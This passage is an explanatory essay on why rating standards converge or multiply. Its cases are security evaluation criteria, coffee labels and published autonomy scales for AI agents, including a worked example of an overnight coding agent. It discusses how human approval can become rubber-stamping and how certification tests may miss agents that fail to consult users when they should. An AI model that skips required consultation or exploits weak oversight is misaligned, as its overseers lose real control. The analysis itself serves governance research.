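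Companies can stay split between two schemes even when *b* is high. At an even split with *b* = 4, each company gets 5 from its favourite and would get 4 from the rival, so none switches. If everyone agreed on A, the companies that prefer A would get 7 and those that prefer B would get 6. Even the companies that gave up their favourite would be better off, but no company can bring this about alone. When *b* is between 1 and 2, agreement is harder to reach. A single scheme still raises the average, but the companies that give up their favourite end up worse off, so someone has to compensate or compel them.

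Companies can also use both schemes. At an even split with *b* = 4, a company that uses both gets the full network benefit, for a total of 7 minus a deduction for the extra work. Using only its favourite is worth 5, so using both is better if the deduction is under 2. The deduction is probably small enough if a second rating means filling in another table, but probably not if it means repeating months of tests.

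A law that cites one scheme raises *b*, because auditors, suppliers and courts begin to work in its terms and using a different scheme from others becomes a bigger disadvantage. Suppose A has a 30% share. With *b* = 0.8, companies that prefer A stay with it, since A is worth 3.24 to them and B is worth 2.56. If a law raises *b* to 4, A is worth 4.2 and B is worth 4.8, so they switch to B. A higher *b* favours whichever scheme is ahead, even if the law cites the other one. But laws usually give the cited scheme a direct advantage too, since using it avoids a penalty. At an even split, a direct advantage of more than 1 outweighs a company's preference for the other scheme, whatever *b* is.

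A cheap crosswalk has the opposite effect. Suppose it lets users of each scheme read ratings from the other and preserves a fraction *k* of the network benefit. Companies then behave as if the network benefit were *b*(1 − *k*). If *b* is 4 and *k* is 80%, this is 0.8, and no company leaves its preferred scheme. At an even split each company gets 6.6, slightly more than the average of 6.5 when everyone uses a single scheme. So a very good crosswalk can beat a common standard, before counting the crosswalk's cost. But if *k* is 50%, companies get only 6 each, and a common standard is better on average. Classes in different schemes often overlap only partly, so *k* might well be low.

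The model leaves out two things that matter in practice. It counts every other user equally, although one large regulator may matter more than a hundred small companies. It also assumes that companies react to current shares, whereas customers in Katz and Shapiro's model act on their expectations.

### Can a worse standard win for good?

If users follow one another, they might all adopt the wrong standard and stay with it. Lock-in means that a scheme stays in use because switching is difficult or expensive, even if a better one exists.

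In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur argued that small chance events can decide which technology wins. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical example. Some adopters prefer technology A and others prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each adopter's favourite is initially worth 2 more to them than the other technology, and every ten adoptions add 1 to a technology's value. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and A's lead can only grow. Which technology reaches such a lead first depends on who happens to arrive early.

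Neither technology is better overall in that example, so the outcome does no general harm. In a different version, A starts at a value of 10 and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first adopter picks A, and so does everyone after. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if all 90 had chosen it.

The most famous supposed case of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. According to David (1985) in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in the 1860s and 1870s partly to stop the type bars of an early machine from jamming. Only a few thousand such machines existed in the United States by the start of 1881, and some later designs had no type bars to jam. But touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and teachers taught it on QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which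 gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. Retraining a typist was expensive, but a manufacturer could change its keyboard cheaply, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

David named three conditions for this kind of lock-in: the parts of a system have to fit together, the system gets cheaper to use as more people adopt it, and people cannot easily recover their investment in it. He also claimed that the keyboard layout August Dvorak patented in 1932 was much better, citing US Navy experiments in which retraining typists paid for itself within ten days.

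Liebowitz and Margolis dispute this in *Path Dependence* (1998). They report that Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak supervised the Navy study, that it was "transparently rigged", and that other studies found little or no advantage for Dvorak's layout. Puffert puts the advantage at 2 to 6% at most in the ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite. Kay goes further in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), arguing that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient solutions to the problems of their time.

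Liebowitz and Margolis also object to the theory in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They separate avoidable errors from two more ordinary situations, choices that last without doing any harm and choices that turn out badly in ways nobody could have foreseen. Only an avoidable error counts as a market failure, and they found no good evidence of one in private markets. In the example where B eventually becomes better, B's owner could offer discounts to early adopters and earn the money back later. Buyers who expected many others to follow would also see that B was the better choice.

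Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger case on the evidence about typing speed. But Puffert points out that they never addressed David's explanation that QWERTY won because typing teachers taught it. QWERTY is therefore poor evidence that markets get stuck with bad standards, though it is fairly good evidence that training can decide which standard wins. Economists also disagree about Britain's small coal wagons. Puffert calls them a strong example of inefficiency, while Liebowitz and Margolis cite research by Van Vleck that found them well suited to British conditions.

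The remedies for lock-in that Liebowitz and Margolis describe work less well for rating scales. Someone who gives a scale away will have no later profits from which to repay early adopters. Votes and court rulings do not reward a better rule the way sales reward a better product, and Liebowitz and Margolis are less confident that people avoid lock-in "where law evolves from law". Even there, lock-in is not automatic. They cite Kobayashi and Ribstein's study of American state statutes for limited liability companies. The statutes grew more alike, but the earliest version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard.

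### Four paths to compatibility

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) compares four ways to get systems to work together: a contest for adoption, negotiation, imposition by a powerful player, and converters.

Contests between standards can be quick, because every sponsor is trying to win early users. They can also make users wait for fear of choosing the losing standard, and those who do choose it can be left with useless equipment. The announcement of a rival format called DIVX, for example, temporarily slowed the adoption of DVDs. Some contests end in a compromise, as when the makers of two kinds of 56K modem eventually agreed on a standard with elements of both. In others, the standards turn out to compete very little because they suit different uses. Bluetooth's designers meant it for home networks, lost that market to Wi-Fi, and found another in headsets and keyboards.

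Negotiation usually happens in a standards organisation, where a large majority has to agree. Engineers can compare the options on their merits, which should produce better standards, but anyone with enough support can hold up a decision. Farrell and Simcoe report that Farrell and Saloner later compared negotiation with market competition in a formal model. In the model, committees reached a common standard more often, but the market picked a winner faster. Combining the two kept much of the market's speed and lowered the risk of several incompatible standards.

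A government, a large customer or a dominant company can also impose a standard. This is the quickest way out of a deadlock, but the result depends on who is in charge. Farrell and Simcoe consider government involvement fairly uncontroversial when the options are equally good and people mainly need to agree on one, such as which side of the road to drive on. For highly technical standards, they warn that officials may lack expertise, be swayed by the industry, or lock everyone into the government's choice.

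Converters let everyone keep their own system, so no one has to pay the whole cost of switching and the parties need not agree on a common standard first. *Compatibility and proprietary standards*, a study of competition between two firms, finds that rivals will agree to provide cheap converters unless network effects are very large. This qualifies Katz and Shapiro's finding that large firms resist compatibility. But conversion is often imperfect. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of device drivers, the programs that translate between a computer and its printer or keyboard. Many people consider these drivers the most common cause of system failures.

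J3016 won by two of these paths, first negotiation with BASt and then adoption by NHTSA, a powerful user. Farrell and Simcoe suspect such combinations often work well, but they found little systematic evidence on how common each path is or which performs best.

### Why scales multiply more easily than machines

Farrell and Simcoe cite Thomas Eisenmann's prediction that one platform will take the whole market when network effects are strong compared with the demand for variety, using several platforms is expensive, and creating a new one is expensive. Rating scales often meet none of these conditions.

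A few people can write a set of AI levels and post it online, whereas a new modem standard needs chips, factories and customers. A scale can also benefit its authors without succeeding. Researchers have little to publish if they use someone else's levels unchanged, but proposing new levels can earn them citations even if no company ever uses those levels to rate a product. A consultancy or standards body has a similar reason to put its name on a new scale. The value of a new scale therefore depends much less on *b* for its authors than for its users.

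A company can also report ratings under several schemes on the same page, whereas a train built for one track gauge can't run on another. People who never exchange ratings also have little reason to share a scale. VHS won the home video market, which Liebowitz and Margolis attribute to its longer recording time, but broadcasters standardised on Beta, which was better for editing. The difference in formats hardly mattered because broadcasters and home users rarely exchanged tapes. An academic who studies how people supervise AI agents and an official who licenses large models may exchange ratings just as rarely.

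This variety gives users a better fit when they want different things. *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (2017) lists conditions under which a split into several standards is instead inefficient: network effects are strong, users have similar tastes, and past investments make it hard to add converters, use several systems or switch together later.

Some scales do become as hard to change as hardware when a rating requires expensive tests, when assessors have trained for years on one method, or when laws and contracts refer to particular classes. All three were true of computer-security ratings.

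### How the security ratings merged

The US Department of Defense published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* in 1983. Most people called it the Orange Book, after the colour of its cover. It had seven classes, from D (minimal protection) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1.

Each class combined a product's security functions with the assurance that they worked, meaning how carefully someone had designed and checked them. A C2 system needed individual logins and a record of what each user did. From B1 upward, the system also had to enforce secrecy labels, so that a user could not simply pass a secret file to someone without clearance. A1 required the same functions as B3, plus a formal mathematical verification of the design.

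The Orange Book's combination of secrecy labels and strong assurance suited an army that wanted both. A bank might have no use for secrecy labels but want equally strong assurance for a system that kept its accounts accurate, and no class in the Orange Book described such a system. J3016 later had a similar problem when it combined how much a feature does with where it can do it.

A federal policy of 1987 gave American agencies five years to bring many of their shared systems up to C2. Because the US government was a very large customer, the policy made C2 valuable to computer makers. Much as in the model, it gave C2 a direct advantage and also gave suppliers and evaluators a reason to use the class in their own work.

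European governments were writing their own criteria. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom combined their efforts in the *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria*, or ITSEC, first published in 1990 and revised in 1991. ITSEC separated functions from assurance. A product's sponsor stated what the product was supposed to protect and how, and evaluators separately graded their confidence in the product from E0 to E6, so the bank could now ask for a high grade without the secrecy labels.

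ITSEC also contained a crosswalk to the Orange Book. C2 corresponded to the function set F-C2 at grade E2, and A1 to F-B3 at E6. Every Orange Book class had a counterpart in ITSEC, but many ITSEC combinations had none in the Orange Book. The bank's system, for example, would have had no equivalent American rating. The crosswalk also did not oblige an American agency to accept a European evaluation.

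In January 1993, Canada published the third version of its own criteria, which also kept functions and assurance separate. The United States had just drafted a replacement for the Orange Book. The draft introduced the *protection profile*, a list of security requirements that a group of buyers writes for a type of product, such as a firewall.

A company that sold the same operating system in all these markets could now face several evaluations, each slow and expensive. In the model's terms, the cost of using several schemes was high. The governments also wanted fairly similar things, and their newer drafts had already moved in the same direction. In June 1993 the organisations behind the American, Canadian and European criteria agreed to merge them. They published the first version of the Common Criteria in January 1996, and ISO adopted a later version as an international standard in 1999.

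The merged scheme, the Common Criteria, lists security functions separately from assurance requirements, as ITSEC and the Canadian criteria did, and takes protection profiles from the American draft. The maker of a product writes a *security target*, which states what the product protects, against which threats and under what assumptions. Evaluators check the product against this target. The scheme groups the assurance requirements into seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1, which relies mainly on testing the functions, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design.

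### Recognition and its limits

A common scale saves little money if every country repeats the evaluation. In 1998 Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to recognise one another's certificates, and a broader arrangement followed in 2000. It covered evaluations up to EAL4, and governments could require their own checks above that level. Some European countries recognised higher levels among themselves, particularly for smart cards, which their laboratories had a lot of experience evaluating.

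Critics soon complained that the process rewarded paperwork. Much of an evaluator's work was reading documents the maker had prepared for the evaluation, and the maker paid the laboratory. A higher level required more documents and closer checking of the design, but it did not necessarily mean that the product could resist a stronger attack, because an evaluation could thoroughly check a modest claim.

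Microsoft's Windows 2000 became the standard example. It received an EAL4 certificate in 2002, with an added requirement for fixing flaws. Its protection profile descended from the Orange Book's C2 class and assumed that users were not hostile and that administrators managed the system well. But many Windows machines were connected to the internet, where some people were hostile. The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro argued that Microsoft had spent millions on documents showing that Windows met an inadequate set of requirements.

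This complaint was largely fair, but much of the trouble came from how people used the levels. Splitting functions from assurance had made the scheme more accurate, but buyers then had to read both the level and the security target, and only the level, such as "EAL4", was short enough to fit in an advertisement.

The countries in the arrangement also could not be sure that different laboratories applied the same level equally strictly. The United States moved away from general assurance levels toward protection profiles with specific tests for each type of product. In 2014 the members narrowed their agreement. After a transition period, they would automatically recognise new certificates only up to EAL2, unless the product met a *collaborative protection profile*, which experts from several countries and from industry write jointly. The scale still had seven levels, but an EAL4 certificate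 that did not use one of these profiles no longer had the same standing abroad.

The European Union has since built its own scheme on the Common Criteria, called the EU Cybersecurity Certification Scheme on Common Criteria (EUCC). It began to apply in February 2025 and replaced the national schemes that covered the same products. All member states recognise its certificates. Certification is voluntary unless another law requires it.

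EUCC has two levels, "substantial" and "high". The level depends on how demanding the search for vulnerabilities was and how capable an attacker the evaluators assumed, not directly on the EAL. An ordinary EAL2 evaluation falls under "substantial" and an ordinary EAL4 evaluation under "high". This partly addresses the complaint about paperwork, because the label now reflects the evaluators' search for ways to break the product. It also adds a second scale to the first, so buyers may see both.

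The merger achieved its aim. Makers can write one kind of security target for many markets, and a buyer in one country can understand a certificate issued in another. But governments found it easier to agree on definitions than to trust each other's evaluators. Companies that rate their own AI models would face the same problem of trust under a common scale, even with identical thresholds.

### Why the coffee labels stayed separate

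Sustainable coffee has had several competing standards for decades. Fairtrade is best known for guaranteeing farmers a minimum price, and Rainforest Alliance for protecting forests and wildlife. UTZ Certified focused on good farming practice and on tracing beans through the supply chain. The Common Code for the Coffee Community, or 4C, set a lower entry requirement so that many ordinary farms could join.

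Reinecke, Manning and Von Hagen (2012), in *The emergence of a standards market*, studied why these standards persisted even though their organisations had similar aims and were promoting increasingly similar rules. They found that the organisations converged on what counts as a proper sustainability standard and how to run one. This shared layer of rules, which they call "meta-standardization", let each organisation claim to be a legitimate standard-setter. The organisations also differentiated themselves through the particular attributes of their standards, which gave each a reason to continue.

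Some of the differences between Fairtrade, UTZ and 4C also came from institutions and market opportunities in the countries where people drink the coffee, according to *National contexts matter* (Manning, Boons and colleagues, 2012). A label that suits shoppers in one country may not suit a large roaster in another.

In the model's terms, these buyers have strong preferences and a small network benefit. Someone who buys Fairtrade coffee because of the minimum price loses little if the neighbours choose a different label. A farm can also hold several certificates, which lets it sell to more buyers. But it then has to deal with several sets of rules and audits, while roasters and shoppers get most of the benefit of the variety. So more labels may survive than would if the people choosing them also paid for the extra audits.

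Meta-standardization differs from a merger because the coffee organisations could agree on how to write and check a standard without agreeing on what farmers must do. It also differs from a crosswalk, since a shared procedure does not tell a buyer how to convert one label into another. The procedure makes the labels more credible but not much easier to compare.

The set of coffee labels has continued to change, with large buyers adding their own while two existing labels merged. *The Rise of Buyer-Driven Sustainability Governance* (2017) found that powerful coffee buyers increasingly treated sustainability as a matter of managing their own suppliers, which led to more company-owned standards and direct projects with farmers as alternatives to independent certification. UTZ and Rainforest Alliance, which had much in common, merged in January 2018 and later replaced their two standards with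 a single one. Fairtrade remained separate.

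## Autonomy scales for AI agents and why they disagree

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, that plans and takes actions to reach a goal. People leave these agents to work alone for hours. Researchers, companies and industry groups have published more than a dozen scales for rating agents' autonomy, and the same agent can be at Level 2 on one scale and Level 4 on another.

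### The older ladders

Scales of this kind began with underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. People usually quote them in roughly this form:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
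4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. It acts, then reports.
8. It acts and reports only if asked.
9. It acts and reports only if it chooses to.
10. It acts and ignores the person.

This ladder describes one decision, but most machines do several jobs. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each one to a different degree. An air-traffic system might collect and analyse radar data almost by itself but leave every decision to the controller, so describing it accurately takes four ratings.

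The US military paid for many studies of autonomy levels before its own advisers, the Defense Science Board, told it in a briefing to "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy". The board's report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), concluded that the levels did little to help people design systems. The levels drew attention to the computer, although success depended on how well the computer and its operators worked together. They also implied that a machine stays at one level for a whole mission, but a drone might steer itself, share the search for a target with a person and leave the decision to fire entirely to a person, all at the same moment. Officials were also spending time and money on reconciling definitions.

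The Board instead wanted a three-part framework in which designers would set out which functions people and computers perform at each level of command, how this changes during a mission, and what trade-offs each choice involves. Bornstein (2015) presented the same framework to industry three years later in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*. But CNA (2017), a research organisation that works for the US military, found that there was still no agreed definition of autonomy.

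The Board's advice suits people who design or buy a system, since they need the detail, but it suits regulators less well because a law has to specify which systems a duty applies to. J3016 appeared two years later and still became useful to regulators. But it covers only driving, a single task that SAE International could define precisely, whereas an AI agent might write code, send emails and spend money within the same hour.

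### An agent that works overnight

Suppose a developer gives a coding agent a list of bugs in a company's payment software one evening. The agent works through the night on a separate copy of the code, choosing its own steps, running tests and revising its work with nobody watching. In the morning the developer reads the changes and decides whether to merge them into the main version. The agent's account doesn't have permission to merge them itself.

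On the 1978 ladder, merging is at level 5 because it requires the developer's approval. The overnight work is at level 7 if the agent writes a report for the developer, and at level 8 if it only keeps a log. A single level for the whole agent can't describe both the overnight work and the morning merge.

### What the recent schemes measure

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed levels for measuring progress toward artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks). Their autonomy levels describe the AI's role as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or, at level 5, fully autonomous agent. They expect more autonomy to become possible as AI gets more capable, and pair the levels with risks, from over-reliance at level 1 to mass job losses at level 4.

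Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted J3016's six levels to agents in general. Their scale, from A.0 to A.5, mostly measures how many tasks a system can do without oversight. At A.2 the person has to stay ready to take control, at A.3 the system does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions, and at A.4 it does everything alone under certain conditions. They separately rate how much the agent can change in the world, how complex its goals are, and how many fields it works in.

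*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines its levels by the user's role. At L1 the user is an operator who directs the work. At L2 the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and can take over at any time. At L3 the user is a consultant who gives feedback but may have no way to take over. At L4 the user is an approver who only clears obstacles, supplies passwords and signs off on consequential actions. At L5 the user is an observer who can switch the agent off.

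Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as something developers choose. The same model with the same tools can be at any of the five levels, depending on when its developers make it stop and ask. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision, while a far more powerful agent that checks every step with its user has low autonomy.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a draft scale whose levels depend on what a person approves. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) describes the scale, which also follows J3016's numbering. At Level 0 the AI only gives advice. A person approves each action at Level 1 and a whole plan at Level 2. At Level 3 people set boundaries, such as a spending limit of $1,000, and the AI asks only when it reaches one. At Level 4 people watch for trouble. At Level 5 the AI sets its own goals, and Reavis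 considers this level unsuitable for any business today.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) measures how far an agent can decide things independently of a human teammate. An L2 agent can do a well-defined sub-task alone, and an L3 agent can also tell when to hand control back. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) puts the agents it studied at L2 on this scale because, although they could get stuck and wait, they did not watch for the limits of their own competence.

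*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by a group at the oil company ExxonMobil, gives each agent two ratings. One rates what the agent can do, from C1 to C5, and the other rates what the company allows it to do, from A1 to A5. The paper compares this to a workplace, where an employee may be able to do something and still need a manager's signature.

One of their agents finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. They rate it C4 because it can plan a whole repair by itself, but run it at A3, under supervision, because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Another helps engineers who must go through about 20,000 field reports a year. They rate it C3 but run it at A2, where it may only give advice, because wrongly sized equipment cannot be corrected once it is down a well.

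Finally, Liu, Saxena and Asthana's *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) assigns agents a risk tier rather than an autonomy level. Assessors score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity and the number of people a failure could affect. They also record its level on Feng and colleagues' scale. The framework classifies an agent as high-risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or is rated L5.

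The table below shows how the overnight agent fits these schemes. It also includes the levels of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Those levels concern what happens before an AI acts.

| Scheme | Best fit | Reason | What the text leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 4, expert | The agent leads the work and the developer gives feedback | It could be a level 2 consultant, since it works only when someone invokes it |
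| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3 | It does most of the work alone but needs a person for a critical decision | A.4, if working on a separate copy counts as "certain circumstances" |
| Feng and colleagues | L4 | The developer signs off on one consequential action | L3, if the developer also comments on the code and asks for changes |
| Reavis | 3 | It acts freely up to a boundary, the main version | 2, if the developer approved a plan in the evening |
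| Mirsky | L2 | A fixed rule returns control to the developer, rather than the agent's own judgement | L3, if it also stops when a bug is beyond it |
| OECD | Low | Merging needs a person's approval | High, if the rating covers the night's work |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability | C4 | They list advanced coding agents here | C3, where they list "some AI coding tools" |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | A3 | They count changes to stored code as reversible | A4, if it can do something irreversible overnight, such as sending data elsewhere |
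| Liu and colleagues | High risk | Nobody oversees it in real time | Medium risk, if someone could step in during the night |

Most of the undecided cases depend on whether the rating covers the night's work or the merge. None of the agent scales defines its task as precisely as J3016 does, so two careful assessors could put the same agent at different levels without either making a mistake.

The test that Feng and colleagues propose can also give a different level from their definition. In this test, called an assisted evaluation, the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it does well enough, it is L5. If not, the user gives gradually more help until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. The overnight agent's level could therefore depend on how the test defines a fixed bug, even though the agent's design stays the same. If the new code only has to work,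 the agent might pass alone and be rated L5. If the code has to reach the main version, the agent will always need an approval and be rated L4.

Two parts of Liu and colleagues' rubric conflict. An L4 agent normally counts as medium risk, but an agent with "no real-time oversight" gets the top score for autonomy, which by itself makes it high-risk. This agent has no real-time oversight because the developer is asleep. Their extra table for coding assistants doesn't resolve the conflict, since it puts agents that run for 30 minutes or more in "Tier 2–3".

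The schemes also treat every approval alike. An agent could write thousands of lines of code overnight, and a developer with ten minutes before a meeting might approve them without really reading them. Feng and colleagues worry about such "rubber stamping", but the agent would still be at L4 on their scale.

### Why a single ladder cannot settle the order

One response to all these scales is to combine them into a single score. Suppose two agents are rated from 1 to 5 on capability and permission. Agent A scores 4 on capability and 2 on permission, while Agent B's scores are the reverse.

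If capability gets 60% of the weight and permission 40%, A scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2 and B scores 2.8. Reversing the weights gives A 2.8 and B 3.2, and equal weights give both 3, so the agents' order depends entirely on the weights.

The right weights depend on what someone is worried about, so a published scale with fixed weights would mislead some of its users. A security officer who fears that a thief will copy the agent and remove its restrictions should give capability the most weight, which puts A first. B comes first for a manager who wants to know what could go wrong tonight, because permission matters more for that question.

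Agent A is realistic. Zheng and colleagues describe running their data-repair agent at C4 and A2, so it recommends repairs and people carry them out. Their rules cap an agent's permission at its capability level, so they would not allow Agent B. But a company that doesn't follow those rules can easily build B, for example by giving a crude purchasing bot a company credit card.

Some schemes avoid weights by using only the highest or lowest rating. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) uses the lowest, so an agent that runs experiments at Level 3 but reasons at Level 2 is a Level 2 agent. Liu and colleagues use the highest. The lowest rating suits a claim of competence, since one weakness can spoil the work, and the highest suits a warning, since one danger is enough to justify it. But A and B both have a lowest rating of 2 and a highest of 4, so neither method can distinguish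 them.

Using the highest rating also tends to fill the top tier. Liu and colleagues apply their rubric to seven typical kinds of agent, and four come out as high-risk and none as low-risk. Even a tool that only suggests the next few words of code comes out as medium-risk, although their table for coding assistants puts such tools in the low tier. They also calculate an average score to separate low from medium, but the average never changes the result, because an average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2 or 3, and a single 2 already makes an agent medium-risk.

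The alternative is to leave the ratings separate, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do. They rate four systems on all four of their properties:

| System | Autonomy | Effect on the world | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

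Claude 3.5 Sonnet rates at least as high as AlphaGo on every dimension, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. It rates below the Waymo car on autonomy and effect on the world but above it on generality, so their order depends on the weights. The same is true of three of the six possible pairs, including this one. AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy rating, so anyone who regulated by autonomy alone would have to treat them alike, even though AlphaGo can only play Go.

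The profiles also have gaps. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent's effect on the world partly by whether its environment is simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that the agent affects the real world only through people. The overnight agent fits the mediated category well until the merge. An agent that transfers money by itself fits none of the three, because it needs no human intermediary and handles no physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say the ratings need refinement, and this gap would be a good place to start.

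### Where all the scales come from

There are many scales, even for a new field. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) collects ways to measure how agent-like a system is and sorts them under five headings: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, pursuit of goals, and consistency over time. The survey has 28 tables, and by a simple count 13 of them are ordered scales for rating an agent or one of its abilities. Four of these scales rate autonomy, and others rate generality, foresight, persistence and goal complexity.

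Many of the remaining tables give formulas rather than levels, including one for how often a person has to intervene. If the overnight agent takes 500 steps and needs one approval, its rate is 0.2%. Unlike a level, this rate can be used in arithmetic, and anyone with the logs can check it. But every intervention counts equally. An agent that asks ten trivial questions in 500 steps has a rate of 2% and looks less autonomous than one that asks only for permission to delete the customer database.

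Some of this variety is unavoidable because the scales measure different properties: what an agent can do, what it is allowed to do, what its user does and how much damage it could cause. A scale for one of these cannot replace a scale for another.

The scales also apply to different things. Morris and colleagues rate AI systems on the way to general intelligence, while the 1978 ladder rates a single decision. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) rates each skill of an agent separately. An agent moves up a level in a skill only after it has performed well and a person has authorised the change, but it moves down automatically if its work gets worse. The overnight agent might then have a high level for fixing typing errors and a low one for changing how payments work.

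A system made of several agents raises the same issue. Zheng and colleagues' data-repair system has four specialised agents, each at C3. Together they can find a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair, so the whole system is at C4, and an inspector who checked each agent separately would underrate it.

The scales also differ because they were written for different purposes. Feng and colleagues wrote for developers who are designing a product. Zheng and colleagues needed levels that lawyers and risk staff could apply across a large company, and chose five because that number worked for them. Reavis wanted a scale that would fit the Cloud Security Alliance's existing catalogue of security controls, and wonders whether three levels would be enough. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* departs from earlier scales because they don't cover how scientists and agents work together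 on a discovery.

Some of the specialised scales differ less than they appear to. *Data Agents* (2026) adapts J3016's six levels to software that manages and analyses data, and *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) takes three levels for medical agents from scales for cars and surgical robots. Both mostly restate the same idea, a gradual transfer of decisions from people to machines, using examples that people in the field, such as hospital staff, will recognise.

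The incentive to publish probably adds to the number of scales, but it is hard to say by how much. *ASTELD* (2026) combines and extends six earlier classifications into a new one with six axes, instead of choosing one of them. This fits the incentive, but the paper also argues that each of the six covers only part of the problem, and it uses the new classification on eight real agent platforms. Differences in properties, units and purposes would produce several scales even without this incentive. The incentive explains near-copies better than it explains schemes like that of Zheng and colleagues, which separates two things that earlier scales had combined.

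### Signs of convergence

Feng and colleagues' five levels are the closest thing to a common scale so far. Liu and colleagues adopted them unchanged. *The Digital Apprentice* describes its approach as consistent with them and adds rules for moving between levels. In the largest use of the levels, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied them to 30 widely used agents, based on public documents and what the companies told the researchers.

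They found that most agents cover a range of levels. A single level on the label would be wrong for these agents some of the time. Chat assistants were mostly at L1 to L3. Browser agents, which click through websites for the user, were at L4 to L5 and gave users little chance to step in. Business platforms were at L1 or L2 while someone was setting up an agent, but the finished agent often ran at L3 to L5, triggered by events such as an incoming email. One product could be at L1 in ordinary chat and as high as L5 in its research mode.

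This is weaker evidence of convergence than it appears, because Feng is also an author of the index. Liu and colleagues' choice is stronger evidence, since they had no part in creating the levels. But they also use the levels in a way Feng and colleagues did not intend. Feng and colleagues' levels describe an agent's design, so an L5 agent in a sealed test environment may be safe. In Liu and colleagues' rubric, L5 means high risk wherever the agent runs.

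The index also matches a level on one scale to a level on another, and the result shows how difficult conversion is. To be included, an agent needed at least "intermediate" autonomy, which is A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. Staufer and colleagues equated this with L2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, but the overnight agent fits A.3 and L4. It meets A.3 because it does most of the work alone and leaves a critical decision to a person. It doesn't meet L2, which requires an agent to plan and work alongside its user. The match did no harm as a rough entry requirement, but in a law or a contract it could put an agent two levels away from the one that fits its description.

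No regulator has adopted any of these agent scales the way NHTSA adopted J3016, and few people yet need to read ratings made by others. Using the same scale as everyone else therefore has little benefit, so developers lose little by choosing whichever one they like.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would give other people a reason to read the ratings. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. An outside body would issue it. They suggest a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluator METR, or a company.

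To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, similar to a safety case, that the agent stays at or below a given level. The outside body would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. If the developer later gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new environment, they would need to renew the certificate, though minor changes could get a quicker review.

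Other developers and other agents could read the certificate before working with the agent. Feng and colleagues point out that a team of only L1 agents would make no progress because each would wait for instructions, while a team of L5 agents would be hard to steer or audit. An assessor could also use the certificate to decide what to test, such as long-term planning at L4 and L5 or the timing of feedback requests at L2 and L3.

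The main weakness is that their assisted evaluation doesn't test what the certificate is meant to guarantee. The evaluation finds the least human involvement an agent needs to succeed, but the certificate is meant to guarantee a minimum of involvement whether the agent needs it or not. A very capable agent might need no help and still deserve an L3 certificate if it reliably consults its user. To show that it does, the tests would have to look for occasions when it should have consulted the user and didn't, and no number of tests can rule these out.

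Technical limits are easier to check. Reavis argues that a written policy on what an AI may do is meaningless if the AI still has access to everything else. An inspector can confirm from the code repository's settings that the overnight agent's account cannot merge. This would support an L4 certificate much better than a hundred test runs in which the agent happened to wait. An inspector cannot do the same for an L3 agent that must consult its user on important choices, because no setting records which choices are important.

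A low autonomy level would also be poor evidence that an agent is safe. Feng and colleagues compare an L5 agent that can earn money by itself with an L4 agent that needs one click of approval to do the same. Safety frameworks that test only whether a model can finish the task alone would treat the L5 agent as more dangerous, even though a careless or malicious user would give the L4 agent its approval.

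## Danger thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

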